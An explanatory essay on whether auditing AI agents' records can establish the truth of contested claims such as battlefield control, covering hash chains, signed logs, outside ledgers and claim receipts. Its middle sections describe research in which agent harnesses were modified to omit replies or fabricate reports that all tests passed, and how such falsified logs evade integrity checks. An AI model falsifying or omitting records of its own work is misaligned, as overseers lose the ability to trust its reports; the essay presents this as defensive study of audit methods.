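# Can auditability establish the truth of contested claims?

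## What does an audit check, and what makes a claim contested?

A system is auditable if someone other than its operator can inspect its actions and sources afterwards. Auditors have long examined the books of companies and public bodies in this way, and researchers have since applied the idea to artificial intelligence, especially to AI agents, which are programs that search, read, write and use other software by themselves. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines auditability as whatever features and processes of an AI system make auditing possible. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) requires the system to leave enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to tell whether it followed policy and, if it did not, who was responsible. Neither definition mentions whether the system's answers are true, but people want true answers when they ask an agent who is winning a war, whether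 a rumour is right or what the public thinks.

### Five questions about one sentence

In an invented example, an AI research agent writes a report on a war that includes the sentence "Brigade B controls the town of T." The agent cites three sources: a statement by the defence ministry on the brigade's side, a video of soldiers raising the brigade's flag on the town hall roof, and a news article announcing the capture. An auditor can ask five separate questions about that sentence.

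1. Did the system do what its record shows? According to the log, the agent ran four searches, opened three pages and wrote the sentence. To rely on this the auditor needs record integrity (assurance that nobody has changed the entries since the system wrote them) and record completeness (assurance that everything that should have gone into the log did).

2. Is each source authentic? A document or image is authentic when it is what it purports to be, though its content may still be false or misleading. Here the ministry really issued the statement, and the video really shows soldiers on that roof on that day. Auditors usually work this out from provenance, the documented origin and history of a file, statement or piece of data.

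3. Does the source say what the agent reports it as saying? This is attribution. The ministry's statement has to contain "has taken control of T" and not, for instance, "is fighting in T".

4. Do the sources together support the claim? Evidence supports a claim when, if accurate, it gives good reason to accept it. Conclusive support would establish the claim outright.

5. Is the claim true?

Suppose the answer to each of the first four questions is yes, but the six soldiers in T had only slipped past the defenders at dawn, climbed to the roof, filmed the flag for a minute and withdrawn. The brigade told its superiors that it had taken the town, the ministry published the brigade's report, and the newspaper rewrote the ministry's statement. The enemy garrison still holds nearly every street, so the claim is false even though the auditor has made no mistake.

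The ministry's statement would establish the claim if it were accurate, but it is not. The video is accurate but insufficient, because it shows a flag on one roof and the enemy could still be in all the other buildings. Having three sources adds little, because independent corroboration requires sources that did not get the claim from each other or from a common origin, and here all three trace back to the brigade.

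A stricter auditor would probably have noticed the common origin and answered no to the fourth question, and that would be a better audit. But an auditor who passes only conclusively supported claims will reject almost every sentence about a moving front line, including the true ones. Even conclusive support depends on the evidence being accurate, which somebody has to check by some means other than reading the agent's log and its citations.

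The town is invented, but Russian soldiers do use the flag trick. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American non-profit that maps the war in Ukraine from public sources, has followed it for a year. ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) reports that since at least September 2025, soldiers have slipped into areas and made a show of raising flags to exploit the methods of people who map the front from public footage. Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2025) reported at the time that ISW judged these to be infiltrations into places the soldiers could not hold. In June 2026, some Russian sources began using AI to insert soldiers and flags into real footage of a settlement instead of infiltrating it. ISW counted at least 35 suspected AI-altered videos in three months, and commercial detection software flagged at least 10 of them with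 high confidence. These videos can pass a location check because the footage often does show the claimed place. An authenticity check may catch them, but the older videos will pass it because they show real flag-raisings, even though they support the same false claim of Russian control.

A source can also be wrong without any deceit by its publisher. ISW (2025) acknowledged that somebody made an unauthorised edit to its interactive map on the night of 15–16 November 2025. Staff removed the edit before the next day's work began. An agent that read the map that night could have cited the genuine page and reported it correctly, yet credited ISW with an assessment that ISW had never made.

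### Which of the five the existing definitions cover

Most of the writing on auditable agents concerns the first question. Nian and colleagues define an audit's verdict as five items: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, which component was responsible, and how well the record is protected against tampering. These items suit their subject, which is agents that delete files, send messages and make payments. They argue that any sixth item would either reduce to one of the five or only constrain the audit's design, and they test this on timeliness, interpretability and privacy. The truth of what the agent writes is neither one of the five items nor one of the candidates they test, so an agent that writes a false sentence about T without breaking any rule passes the audit.

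Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, think this is not enough for agents that produce research reports. Their best example is The AI Scientist, an automated research system from the company Sakana. It tried to make neural network training more efficient, measured 23 per cent more computation and 18 per cent more running time, and still reported improved efficiency because accuracy was higher. The logs showed what code had run, which was a good answer to the first question, but reviewers needed hours to answer the fourth and work out that the evidence did not support the conclusion.

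Their remedy is to link every claim to the passages that back it. They call a research agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify "claim correctness" with far less effort than it took to generate the claim, using only the agent's output, a graph of its evidence and the cited sources. This definition suggests that an audit could answer the fifth question, but none of the four quantities they propose to measure tests whether a source is right. These are the share of claims with a complete trail, the share of citations that support their claims, the share of conflicts between sources that the agent discloses, and the time a reviewer needs. They also want agents to record an estimate of source reliability, but none of the four measures uses it. In their graph a source is by definition a node with nothing leading into it, so the trail for T ends at the ministry's statement and leaves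 out whatever lies behind it, which is all that matters in this case.

NashNova Research's *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on 230 real financial requests, distinguishes more clearly between whether a claim is supported and whether it is true. Its auditors judge each factual claim twice. They first ask whether the agent's own trace of retrieved text and calculations backs the claim, and call it grounded if so. They then ask whether the evidence, with fresh searches where necessary, verifies or refutes it. A claim that repeats a wrong figure from one of the agent's tools still counts as grounded. Failing an audit doesn't prove a claim false either, since between 43 and 91 per cent of the claims that an auditor would have flagged for lack of backing were correct.

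T lacks the second of those judgements. Auditors checking a company's revenue can use official documents and primary data, which *AgenticFinBench* prioritises, and investors on both sides of a trade will accept the same filing. The official documents for T are the statements of two defence ministries, and the dispute is about those statements.

### Truth, evidence and agreement

A claim is true when things are as it describes them. Evidence is whatever gives someone reason to believe it, and agreement is a fact about the people who believe it. Any of the three can occur without the others. The brigade might have taken T an hour ago without anyone having reported it yet, in which case the claim that T has fallen is true but unsupported. Or the ministry, the newspaper and all its readers might agree that T has fallen while the garrison still holds it.

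Among philosophers who study how people gain knowledge from one another, Alvin Goldman judges social practices by whether they lead people to true beliefs, whereas Steve Fuller starts from what a society accepts as knowledge. Asking whether an audit establishes the truth applies Goldman's standard, under which an audit that convinced everyone of something false would have failed.

For many claims, the distinction between inspecting an agent's work and verifying its claim makes little practical difference. Suppose the agent writes that three shops sold 412 items in total and cites their figures of 120, 142 and 150. An auditor who repeats the addition both inspects the agent's work and verifies the sum, though not the shops' own counts. Or suppose the agent writes that one football club beat another 2–1 and cites the league's published results. The auditor only has to read those results, because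 football matches are settled by adjudication, a procedure that gives a disputed question an official answer, whether or not that answer is true. If the referee gave the winning goal and the league let it stand, the club won even if the ball never crossed the line, because winning a match means winning it officially. Short of a misprint or a later annulment, checking the citation also checks the fact.

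The league's page also provides ground truth, meaning an answer that can be used to score a claim or a method and that was obtained independently of that method. With enough match results, one could measure how often an agent is right. Nobody can provide comparable answers about what happened in the streets of T on a given afternoon.

### Four reasons why a claim is contested

A contested domain is a subject on which informed parties dispute the facts and no check that all of them accept is available when someone makes the claim. Acceptance by all parties is hard to get. ISW does careful work, but it describes its purpose as helping the United States "achieve U.S. strategic objectives", and Moscow will not accept its judgment. Four things can make a claim contested, and often several act at once.

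The facts behind a claim may be hidden, and even a good log of an agent's work cannot contain what no source has released. Armies conceal where their soldiers are, and some of those who know choose not to tell. ISW uses no classified material and does not map the locations of Ukrainian units, according to the notes on method in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment*. In early October 2026, the chief of Russia's General Staff claimed that Russia had captured 92 settlements since the start of September. Russia counted the town of Dobropillia among its gains, Ukraine's General Staff said the town remained in Ukrainian hands, and Reuters could not verify either account, according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Russia’s claimed territorial advances are ‘an illusion’*.

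The sources may have an interest in the answer. At a meeting with his commanders on 3 July 2026, Vladimir Putin claimed advances in Kostyantynivka that ISW considers greatly exaggerated. The next day, according to his aide, he stressed the town's seizure in a call with Donald Trump. Paton Walsh, Butenko and Tarasova-Markina (2026) reject the claim in their headline, *Putin’s false claim of the capture of one Ukrainian town*. ISW also thinks that some Russian units may publish altered footage to persuade their own leadership that they have met a deadline, so a general may be repeating in good faith what a battalion made up. But an interest in making a claim does not make it false. Ukraine had an interest in denying that it had lost the village of Kozacha Lopan, and its denial fits the finding in ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 2, 2026* that Russian forces were present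 in only 13.39 per cent of the village.

Sometimes a claim is contested because the evidence that would settle it has not arrived yet. In October 2025 the Russian General Staff claimed to have encircled 18 Ukrainian battalions in Kupyansk. Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, later appeared there in public, which in the view of the Institute for the Study of War decisively disproved the claim. An agent's log from October would be the same before and after that visit, because the evidence that settled the matter came from outside the log.

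The last reason is that a claim's wording may not refer to a single fact. In February 2026 Ukrainian forces were counterattacking around several southern villages, and Conflict Intelligence Team's *Dispatch, Feb. 20–23, 2026* compared two assessments of the same ground. An analyst named Molin mapped the area as under Ukrainian control, while John Helin of Black Bird Group, another team that maps the war, held that the Ukrainians had only widened the contested zone. The two are not rival propagandists, and Ukrainian officials also disagreed among themselves about who controlled the terrain in the south, which ISW (2026) attributed largely to the intricacy of the front line.

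The word "controls" doesn't specify how many soldiers a side needs in a town, for how long, or how few enemies can remain. ISW (2026) now maps infiltrations separately from verified advances and uses "control" only as US military doctrine defines it. In *The Grey Zone*, the military mapping blogger delwinstrategy argues that the criteria may legitimately vary with the map's purpose. Someone tracking how often positions change hands should mark control as soon as footage shows it, while someone drawing a stable line should wait. The sentence about T could therefore be true on one such map and false on another. Claims about agents can have a similar problem. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) rejects "our agent is safe" before reading any record, partly because the claim comes with no rule for deciding it.

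Differences in wording don't explain every disagreement, though. Putin claimed that his forces had seized 270 square kilometres of Donetsk Oblast in August 2026. ISW found evidence that they had seized 73.14 square kilometres and had advanced and infiltrated into 104.44. Even if both figures are added together and counted as "seized", the total is more than 90 square kilometres below Putin's claim.

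The reasons a claim is contested vary by field. In geopolitics, claims are contested mostly because facts are hidden and sources have a stake in the outcome, and partly because words like "control" or "ceasefire" are ambiguous. Rumours are contested mainly because evidence arrives late. A rumour is an unverified report in circulation, and it may be true. If a baker in the next village hears from a cousin that B has taken T, the report is a rumour even if B has taken T. An auditor can sometimes trace who told whom, but that does not show whether the first person in the chain was in a position to know.

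Claims about public opinion are contested mainly because their wording is ambiguous. Suppose the agent's next sentence is "The people of T support the brigade." "The people of T" might mean those still living there or might include the thousands who fled. "Support" might mean preferring the brigade to the other army, approving of its conduct, or wanting it to stay after the war. Residents also have good reason to hide their views when armed men are in the street, and whoever pays for the poll may have an interest in its result. But even an auditor who knew everyone's views could not check the claim until someone specified which people and what kind of support it meant.

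## What can the records of a system prove?

The log behind the sentence about T listed four searches, three opened pages and one written sentence. It came from the agent's harness, the program that runs the agent. The harness passes text to the language model, carries out the model's searches and records what happened. An auditor who arrives a week later has to work out from the log whether those eight things happened and whether anything else did.

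### How software protects a log

Each time the agent acts, the harness adds an entry to a log. The entry for a search might hold the time, the exact query and the results. If the log is an ordinary file, anyone who can write to it can later change the query without leaving a trace.

The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, the harness computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

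$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the entry, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of data end to end. If somebody edits the second search, $e_2$, after the run, the auditor recomputes $h_2$ and gets a different value from the one in the log. If the editor has also replaced $h_2$, the logged $h_3$ no longer matches its recomputed value.

The editor can get around this by recomputing all seven fingerprints from $h_2$ to $h_8$, which takes a computer far less than a second. Making the fingerprints depend on a secret key stops anyone who doesn't have the key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports five kinds of attack on a keyed chain of ten entries, such as deleting an entry from the middle, or forging one fingerprint and changing the next entry to match. The check caught all 500 attempts. This is the expected mathematical result when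 the attacker doesn't have the key, so the test mostly confirms that the software works as intended.

None of those attacks cut entries off the end of the chain, and the chain alone is not enough to detect such a cut. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents that design genomes, points out that the first five entries of a valid chain of eight are also a valid chain of five.

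Digital signatures let outsiders check the log too. The operator signs the entries with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that they came from the key's holder and have not changed since. But the operator can still write a different log and sign that one.

To rule this out, someone other than the operator has to hold a checkpoint, which records the log's latest fingerprint and number of entries. The harness sends a checkpoint at intervals to a customer, an auditor or a public timestamping service. If the operator later rewrites or shortens the log, it will no longer match the checkpoint. The operator can still rewrite entries added since the last checkpoint, so shorter intervals leave fewer entries exposed. *BioFirewall* has a place to connect an outside store of this kind but does not run one, so an administrator who controls both the log and the program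 that checks it could rewrite the log undetected.

Nian and colleagues grade logs on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can alter an entry unnoticed. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 requires a hash chain, and level 3 requires digital signatures. No level requires an outside checkpoint, so the operator of a level 3 log could still have rewritten it and signed it again. Signing late has a similar weakness, because a signature added today doesn't show whether the entries were altered before they were signed.

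Recording an agent's actions need not slow it down much. Nian and colleagues cite a test of Aegis, a tool that some of them built. Aegis checks each action before the agent takes it and writes a signed and chained record. In the test, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, whereas a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

### What else the log has to contain

An unaltered log can still be useless if it leaves out what the auditor needs. Nian and colleagues therefore match each of the five items in their audit verdict to a dimension of auditability, and any one dimension can fail even if the other four are met.

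| Dimension | The auditor's question | Example of a log that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows that the agent ran a search but omits the query |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It shows an email going out but omits the policy check that had blocked an earlier version |
| Policy checkability | Is there enough here to tell whether the agent complied? | The policy forbids sources more than a week old, and the log has no publication dates |
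| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | One agent delegated the task to another, and only the second one appears |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Anyone at the company can edit it |

A proven result on policy checkability is that if a policy depends on a field missing from every relevant log entry, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied. For example, if a policy depends on publication dates, a million entries without them are no more useful than ten. "Undecidable" is treated as a third outcome, alongside "comply" and "violate".

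They leave each deployer to decide what score on each dimension is high enough, and offer no guidance on how to decide. They have not yet fully audited a single deployed system on all five dimensions, and their supporting evidence comes from their own tools.

### What a claim needs before anyone can check it

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to allow "the automatic recording of events". The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It may not cover an agent that writes about a war, because whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. Zhao, a co-author of *Auditable Agents*, objects that the article requires recording but does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them.

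Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when its author has specified four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records needed, which must be obtainable, and who writes each of them;
- the rule for deciding.

Many contested claims have the form "every action of this kind met the policy". An auditor marks such a claim *contradicted* if the records establish that even one action broke the policy. The auditor marks it *supported* if every recorded action complied and there is evidence that the records include every action of that kind. Otherwise, the auditor marks it *undecidable* and names the missing record.

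Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7, which requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the exact attachment before the email is sent. A different team runs the authorisation server, which issues and logs each approval as a "grant". The auditor receives the agent's log, the server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway that all external email passes through.

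The configuration files alone can't show whether the agent complied in March, because they show what it could do, not what it did. The logs are more useful. On 4 March the server logged an approval at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient, so that email complied. On 6 March the agent sent an attachment to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for the period, has no grant for the email. P-7 requires a grant, so this email contradicts the claim about the whole of March. A hundred emails like the one on 4 March would not have proved the claim, because another might have gone out without a grant.

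The verdict on the press email depends on the server's log being complete. For another email, the firm lost the relevant hour of the log during a storage migration, so the absence of a grant in the surviving records does not show that nobody gave one. An auditor would be wrong to report a violation, but should report the loss of the log as a separate failing.

The gateway's log shows four emails with attachments. The agent's log has a valid signature and an unbroken chain, but it contains only the first three. Perhaps the agent sent the fourth by a route that the harness does not log, or the harness dropped the entry, or an employee used the same account.

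### Two histories with the same signed log

Zhao proves that sealing cannot rule out a missing entry like this one when the auditor has only the audited party's own records. The proof assumes that the operator and its agent may leave actions out of their log but never add actions that did not happen, and that independent parties, such as the teams running the gateway and the server, accurately record what passes through their systems. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

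Now take two possible histories of the same month.

1. The agent sends two emails, *a* and *b*, and a person has approved a grant for each. The agent's log contains both, and the claim that every email had a grant is true.
2. The agent sends *a* and *b* as before, and also *c*, for which there is no grant. The agent's log leaves out *c*, and the claim is false.

The agent's log is the same in both histories. The fingerprints and signatures depend only on the log's entries, so they can be the same too. A checkpoint held by another party doesn't help distinguish the histories, because it is a fingerprint of those same entries. A rule that uses only these records must therefore give the same verdict in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

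Stronger cryptography would not change this. The auditor needs a record that differs between the two histories. The gateway's log is one, because it contains *c*. Alone, that entry shows only that the email went out, but combined with a complete log of grants that has none for *c*, it contradicts the claim.

The same proof applies to a research agent. Suppose the operator says the agent opened no page denying the capture of T. In one history, the agent opened three pages, none of which denied it. In another, it also opened the enemy ministry's denial, but the harness left that page out of the log. The signed log is the same in both, so a reader of the report can't use it to tell which happened.

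An outside record is necessary here, but it may not be enough, because an action could bypass the gateway too. Zhao has not tested the method on a real agent. The assumption that nobody writes false entries is also optimistic, since a harness can add false entries to a log as easily as it can omit real ones.

### Comparing the log with one kept outside

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a popular program for running coding agents, and modified aider to write false records while the agent worked. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had never written, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs, as it should have, because nobody had changed the entries after aider wrote them.

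They also kept a second log, which they call a ledger, outside the harness's control. A harness has to call the model, so they routed its calls through a program that recorded every request and reply. They also recorded every process that started and every file that changed on the machine. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps its latest fingerprint. Software then compares the two logs, treating text found only in the ledger as an omission and text found only in the harness's log as an addition or an alteration. The comparison caught all 14 omissions and all 14 fabrications.

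This test was easy because Dai and colleagues knew in advance what was false. For a harder test, they fixed all the comparison rules before recording 84 new runs with a model from a different company. They then copied 66 of these logs and made one careful alteration in each copy. The comparison caught 64 of the 66 altered copies and flagged none of the 84 originals. In an earlier test, it caught 109 of 115 altered logs but, with the exemptions chosen beforehand, also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered ones. They cut the 37 to 1 by adding exemptions after reading the logs, so the later test is better evidence.

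The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and requests a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the logs of 19 of 28 unmodified runs were missing tool calls. Every entry in those logs is true and the logs look complete, as in the second of Zhao's histories, although here nobody meant to hide anything.

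Reading a log more carefully is a poor substitute for having a second log to compare it with. Dai and colleagues showed altered and unaltered logs to three language models. Two of them identified about half of the altered logs. The third identified 85 per cent, but it also wrongly flagged 42 per cent of the unaltered ones. Three people also read each log, and their majority verdict identified 37 per cent of the altered ones. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that rested on something beyond the agent's own words.

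Few auditors will have a ledger to compare with. Dai and colleagues used a language model to examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. An analysis using another company's model gave the same result.

A ledger also has weak points, since an operator who runs it could rewrite it. For the 84 later runs, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls and found that every one matched the ledger exactly. If the provider keeps no copies, the auditor has to trust the operator.

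A harness could also give the model false information. In one experiment, the harness changed the output of failed tests to a pass before the model saw it, so the record of the model's traffic contained the false output too. The record of processes still revealed the change in all 11 cases where a test had failed, because it included the return code, which signals whether a program succeeded. If a harness altered the ministry's statement about T before passing it to the model, a return code would probably not reveal the change. The auditor would need a copy of the page made as it arrived from the web.

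### Tying a sentence to its source and its run

A report may contain fifty sentences and its log a thousand entries, so even a complete and honest log leaves the reader to work out which entries belong to which sentence. A genuine citation and a genuine log can also end up together by mistake or by design, for instance if somebody attaches the citation from yesterday's run to a sentence from today's. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, propose that the system issue a receipt for each claim. For "Brigade B controls the town of T", the receipt would identify:

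- the event in the log that contains the sentence, and the characters at which it starts and ends;
- the passage in the ministry's statement, with its position, exact wording and fingerprint;
- the whole sequence of events up to the answer, in order, as a single fingerprint;
- the version of the statement that the agent read, and whether it had permission to read it.

The system then computes one more fingerprint over all of this. Leaving out a fixed label, it is

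$$D_{\text{joint}} = H(D_{\text{exec}} \,\|\, h_c \,\|\, \rho_c \,\|\, H_R \,\|\, H_m)$$

where $D_{\text{exec}}$ is the fingerprint of the events, $h_c$ that of the sentence, $\rho_c$ the sentence's position, $H_R$ the fingerprint of the source references, and $H_m$ that of the details identifying the run and the versions of its sources. A checking program rebuilds each part from the stored files. If somebody has moved the receipt to another sentence, another run or another version of the page, at least one part should fail to match.

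Hu and colleagues made 1,280 such substitutions. The check detected 1,275 of them and wrongly rejected about 0.3 per cent of genuine receipts. Most of the benefit comes from tying the parts together. When they moved claims from one answer to another, receipts caught 99 per cent of the swaps, compared with 18 per cent for a citation and a separate log, and 23 per cent when the citation and log shared a run number.

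The receipt's version field would have helped with the unauthorised edit to the Institute for the Study of War's map by showing that the agent had read the map as it stood that night. An auditor could also have seen that the institute had since removed the edit.

A valid receipt does not show that the passage supports the sentence, and Hu and colleagues treat support as a separate question. Their simplest test of support accepts a passage if it contains at least half of the claim's words, ignoring words of one letter. By this test, "Brigade B has lost the town of T" supports "Brigade B controls the town of T", because four of the five remaining words match. Human annotators labelled 384 pairs of claims and passages, and the simple test accepted 32 per cent of the pairs they judged unsupported.

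A stricter test also compares numbers, names and dates and looks for contradictions. It accepted 7.3 per cent of the unsupported pairs. For kinds of error that Hu and colleagues had kept out of its calibration, the rate was 9.4 per cent, and it also rejected about 16 per cent of the claims that did have support. That is a big improvement, but a reader who relied on it to check a long report should still expect some unsupported sentences to get through. The test would rightly accept the sentence about T, because the ministry's statement supports it.

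All of this assumes that neither the program running the agent nor the program logging events falsifies anything during the run. The system computes the fingerprint of the events only after the agent has answered, so a harness like the modified aider could invent a search, log it, and issue a receipt that passes every integrity check. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding an outside anchor, such as an authenticated source of events or special hardware that certifies them. A ledger like the one in *Hearsay* could partly serve as that anchor.

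### What an auditor could establish about the agent that wrote about T

Suppose the operator had used all of these methods, so that an outside ledger recorded all traffic with the model and the web, the model's provider kept its own copies, and every sentence had a receipt. The auditor could then establish that the agent sent these four queries, that the model received the text of these three pages, and that it wrote "Brigade B controls the town of T" after receiving the ministry's statement. If the agent could reach the web only through the ledger, the auditor could also establish that the agent never opened the enemy ministry's denial. That would be useful evidence of a one-sided search.

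These findings would be quite secure, provided that nothing bypassed the ledger, its keeper did not collude with the operator, and nobody stole a key. But according to Zhao, even complete records cannot show what an approver understood or intended. It would be similarly hard to establish why the model wrote "controls" and not "claims to control", because the reasons a model gives can differ from what produced its behaviour.

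The ledger would also contain the ministry's words exactly as the model received them. But as Dai and colleagues point out, witnessing a statement is not the same as witnessing what it describes. Every check in this audit would give the same result whether the brigade held the whole town or had spent one minute on a roof.

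## How much should a passed audit raise confidence in a claim?

The argument that no audit of the agent's records can show who held T has three premises:

1. The contents of a record depend only on what the system did and what reached it.
2. The system could have done and received exactly the same things whether or not the claim was true.
3. A check that uses only the record gives the same result whenever the record is the same.

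So no such check can show whether the claim is true. Zhao's proof about missing log entries has the same form, but in that case an auditor could use an outside log to find out what the agent had sent. No log of the agent's work records who holds a town, which is the open question here.

The second premise fails for claims like the three shops' total, where an auditor would find a wrong sum by checking the record. The argument applies to claims whose truth depends on something outside the record.

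In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) accept this limit for their own design. They propose a standard format for recording an AI system's reasoning that lists each claim with its evidence, the tests it passed or failed, and a verdict. The system may not save a memory or approve a plan without such a record, and programs called gates block any plan whose record fails a test.

Their invented example is a flood rescue. A planning program proposes sending a boat through a short channel, and a forecasting model gives the plan a success score of 0.92. Other entries in the record indicate that the flood is far outside the conditions the model's forecasts cover, so a gate in the system holds the boat back. The record lists the missing evidence as a current observation of the channel. A drone flies over and finds debris blocking the way, and the boat takes a longer route.

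Chang and Chang write, "Gates verify field consistency, not field truth." In this case, the gate detected a conflict between entries, but only the drone could find the debris. If the program writing the record had misreported the model's limits, the gate could have let the boat go.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tools for tracing what agents do, similarly treats the trustworthiness of a record and the correctness of its contents as "independent axes". This means that either can occur without the other, but a passed audit can still be some evidence for a claim.

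### How often true and false claims pass

How much a passed audit should raise confidence in a claim depends on how often true claims pass and how often false ones do. The argument from identical records shows only that a true claim and a false one can leave the same record, and a defender of audits can fairly object that no method gives certainty. For example, a thermometer can read 39 degrees when a child has no fever, because thermometers break. Parents still act on the reading because it is far more common in children with a fever than in children without one.

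Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 50 per cent chance is odds of 1 and a 75 per cent chance is odds of 3. Once a claim has passed an audit, its odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{false})}$$

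The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If false claims pass the audit as often as true ones, the ratio is 1 and a pass should not change anyone's confidence in the claim.

Suppose two news agencies each publish 100 claims written by AI agents, and 50 of each agency's claims are true. An auditor removes exactly the claims with invented sources. Agency A's agents rarely invent sources, and most of its false claims come from real sources that were wrong. Agency B's agents often invent sources, and nearly all of its false claims come from those inventions.

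| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims removed | 2 | 2 |
| False claims removed | 10 | 45 |
| Claims left | 88 | 53 |
| True claims among those left | 48 (55%) | 48 (91%) |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| True claims among those removed | 2 of 12 (17%) | 2 of 47 (4%) |

The auditor worked equally well at both agencies, but a pass should raise confidence much more at agency B because the audit checks for what usually goes wrong there.

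Catching more fabricated sources barely raises the share of A's remaining claims that are true. If the auditor had missed one fabricated source in ten, that share would have been about 54.0 per cent instead of 54.5 per cent, whereas B's would have fallen from 91 to about 84 per cent. A second audit of the same kind would not change either agency's share, because no fabricated sources are left to find.

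How much confidence a passed audit justifies also depends on the share of claims that were true before the audit. If only 10 of B's 100 claims had been true, with true and false claims passing at the same rates as before, only about 52 per cent of the remaining claims would be true. When two reports carry the same certificate, readers should therefore put less trust in one on a subject where most claims are false.

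The bottom row of the table shows that failing an audit can be strong evidence against a claim even when passing is only weak evidence for it. At A, a reader has good reason to doubt the 12 rejected claims but hardly any new reason to believe the other 88. The strength of the evidence from a failed audit depends on why the claim was rejected. A fabricated source is a good reason to doubt a claim, but many of the claims in AgenticFinBench that only lacked support in the agent's trace were correct.

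### What the audit of T is worth

The report on T resembles agency A's output. Its sources are real, and the error comes from the brigade. For the reader, a perfect audit is like having read the ministry's statement and the news article and watched the video. It removes any doubt about whether the agent made up or misquoted these sources, which is useful if the agent is careless. The reader still has to decide how far to believe the ministry.

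Suppose the ministry announces a capture for 90 of every 100 towns its soldiers take and for 60 of every 100 they only raid. The likelihood ratio of a genuine announcement is 90 to 60, or 1.5. A reader who thought a capture and a raid equally likely should go from 50 to 60 per cent confidence in a capture after seeing an announcement. An unaudited report of an announcement is weaker evidence, because the announcement may never have been made. An audit can raise the report's likelihood ratio to 1.5, but improving the agent's log cannot raise it further. To become more confident, the reader needs other evidence about the town, or about how often the ministry's announcements are wrong.

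### The case for auditable systems

The arithmetic so far assumes that the claims existed before the auditor arrived. But an operator who expects an audit may behave differently, and this is probably the best argument for auditable systems. Suppose B's operator withholds the 47 claims with fabricated sources. Readers then see 53 claims, 48 of them true, and the auditor has nothing to remove. A pass no longer distinguishes one of B's claims from another, but readers have more reason to trust each of them because the operator expected an audit.

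The operator could instead find a real source for each of the 47 claims. The sources for the 45 false ones would have to be mistaken or lying. All 100 claims would then pass, but still only 50 would be true. Such sources are easy to find in a war, because a ministry can issue a false statement with almost no effort or risk. Genuine footage is harder to produce, since soldiers risk their lives to raise a flag in a defended town, so an audit that insists on it at least makes lying harder.

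Records also let people who disagree check each other's work. An analyst on the enemy's side can see that the sentence about T rests on one brigade's word and a view of one roof, and may have footage from the next street that the operator's own auditor would never have seen. But operators have to release the records first. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems that automate parts of scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83 per cent of the systems, but only 38 per cent came with the execution traces or random seeds that an outsider needs to reproduce a particular run.

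Outside scrutiny can change what a result means. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny of how the laboratory identified its products showed that its success depended on whether those identifications were reliable.

When a claim turns out to be false, a record helps to locate the error. Chang and Chang compare their records to a flight recorder, which is indispensable after a crash even though it doesn't fly the aircraft. If the enemy garrison appears on film in the centre of T a fortnight later, the operator can see from the log that the agent quoted the ministry correctly. A model that quotes more accurately would therefore not have helped, and the agent should instead stop treating the ministry's word as sufficient.

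The operator can also search for every other sentence that relied on the same statement and correct them together. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns AI systems for open-ended scientific research, recommends keeping failed tool calls, missing measurements and rejected explanations in the record, because they limit how much anyone should conclude from a result. It also recommends keeping old observations linked to the conditions in which researchers made them, so that others can reinterpret them later without changing the original record. An operator could do the same with the flag video, which is still good evidence that soldiers reached the roof even once it is no longer good evidence that they held the town.

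These benefits are plausible, but *TRACE* contains no experiment that demonstrates them, and the numbers in its flood example are made up. Chang and Chang plan to test their design by running two identical agents for several weeks. One will save memories only after they pass the gate, and the other will save them freely. If the first agent doesn't make fewer errors and repeat fewer of them, they say they will conclude that the record is only an archive.

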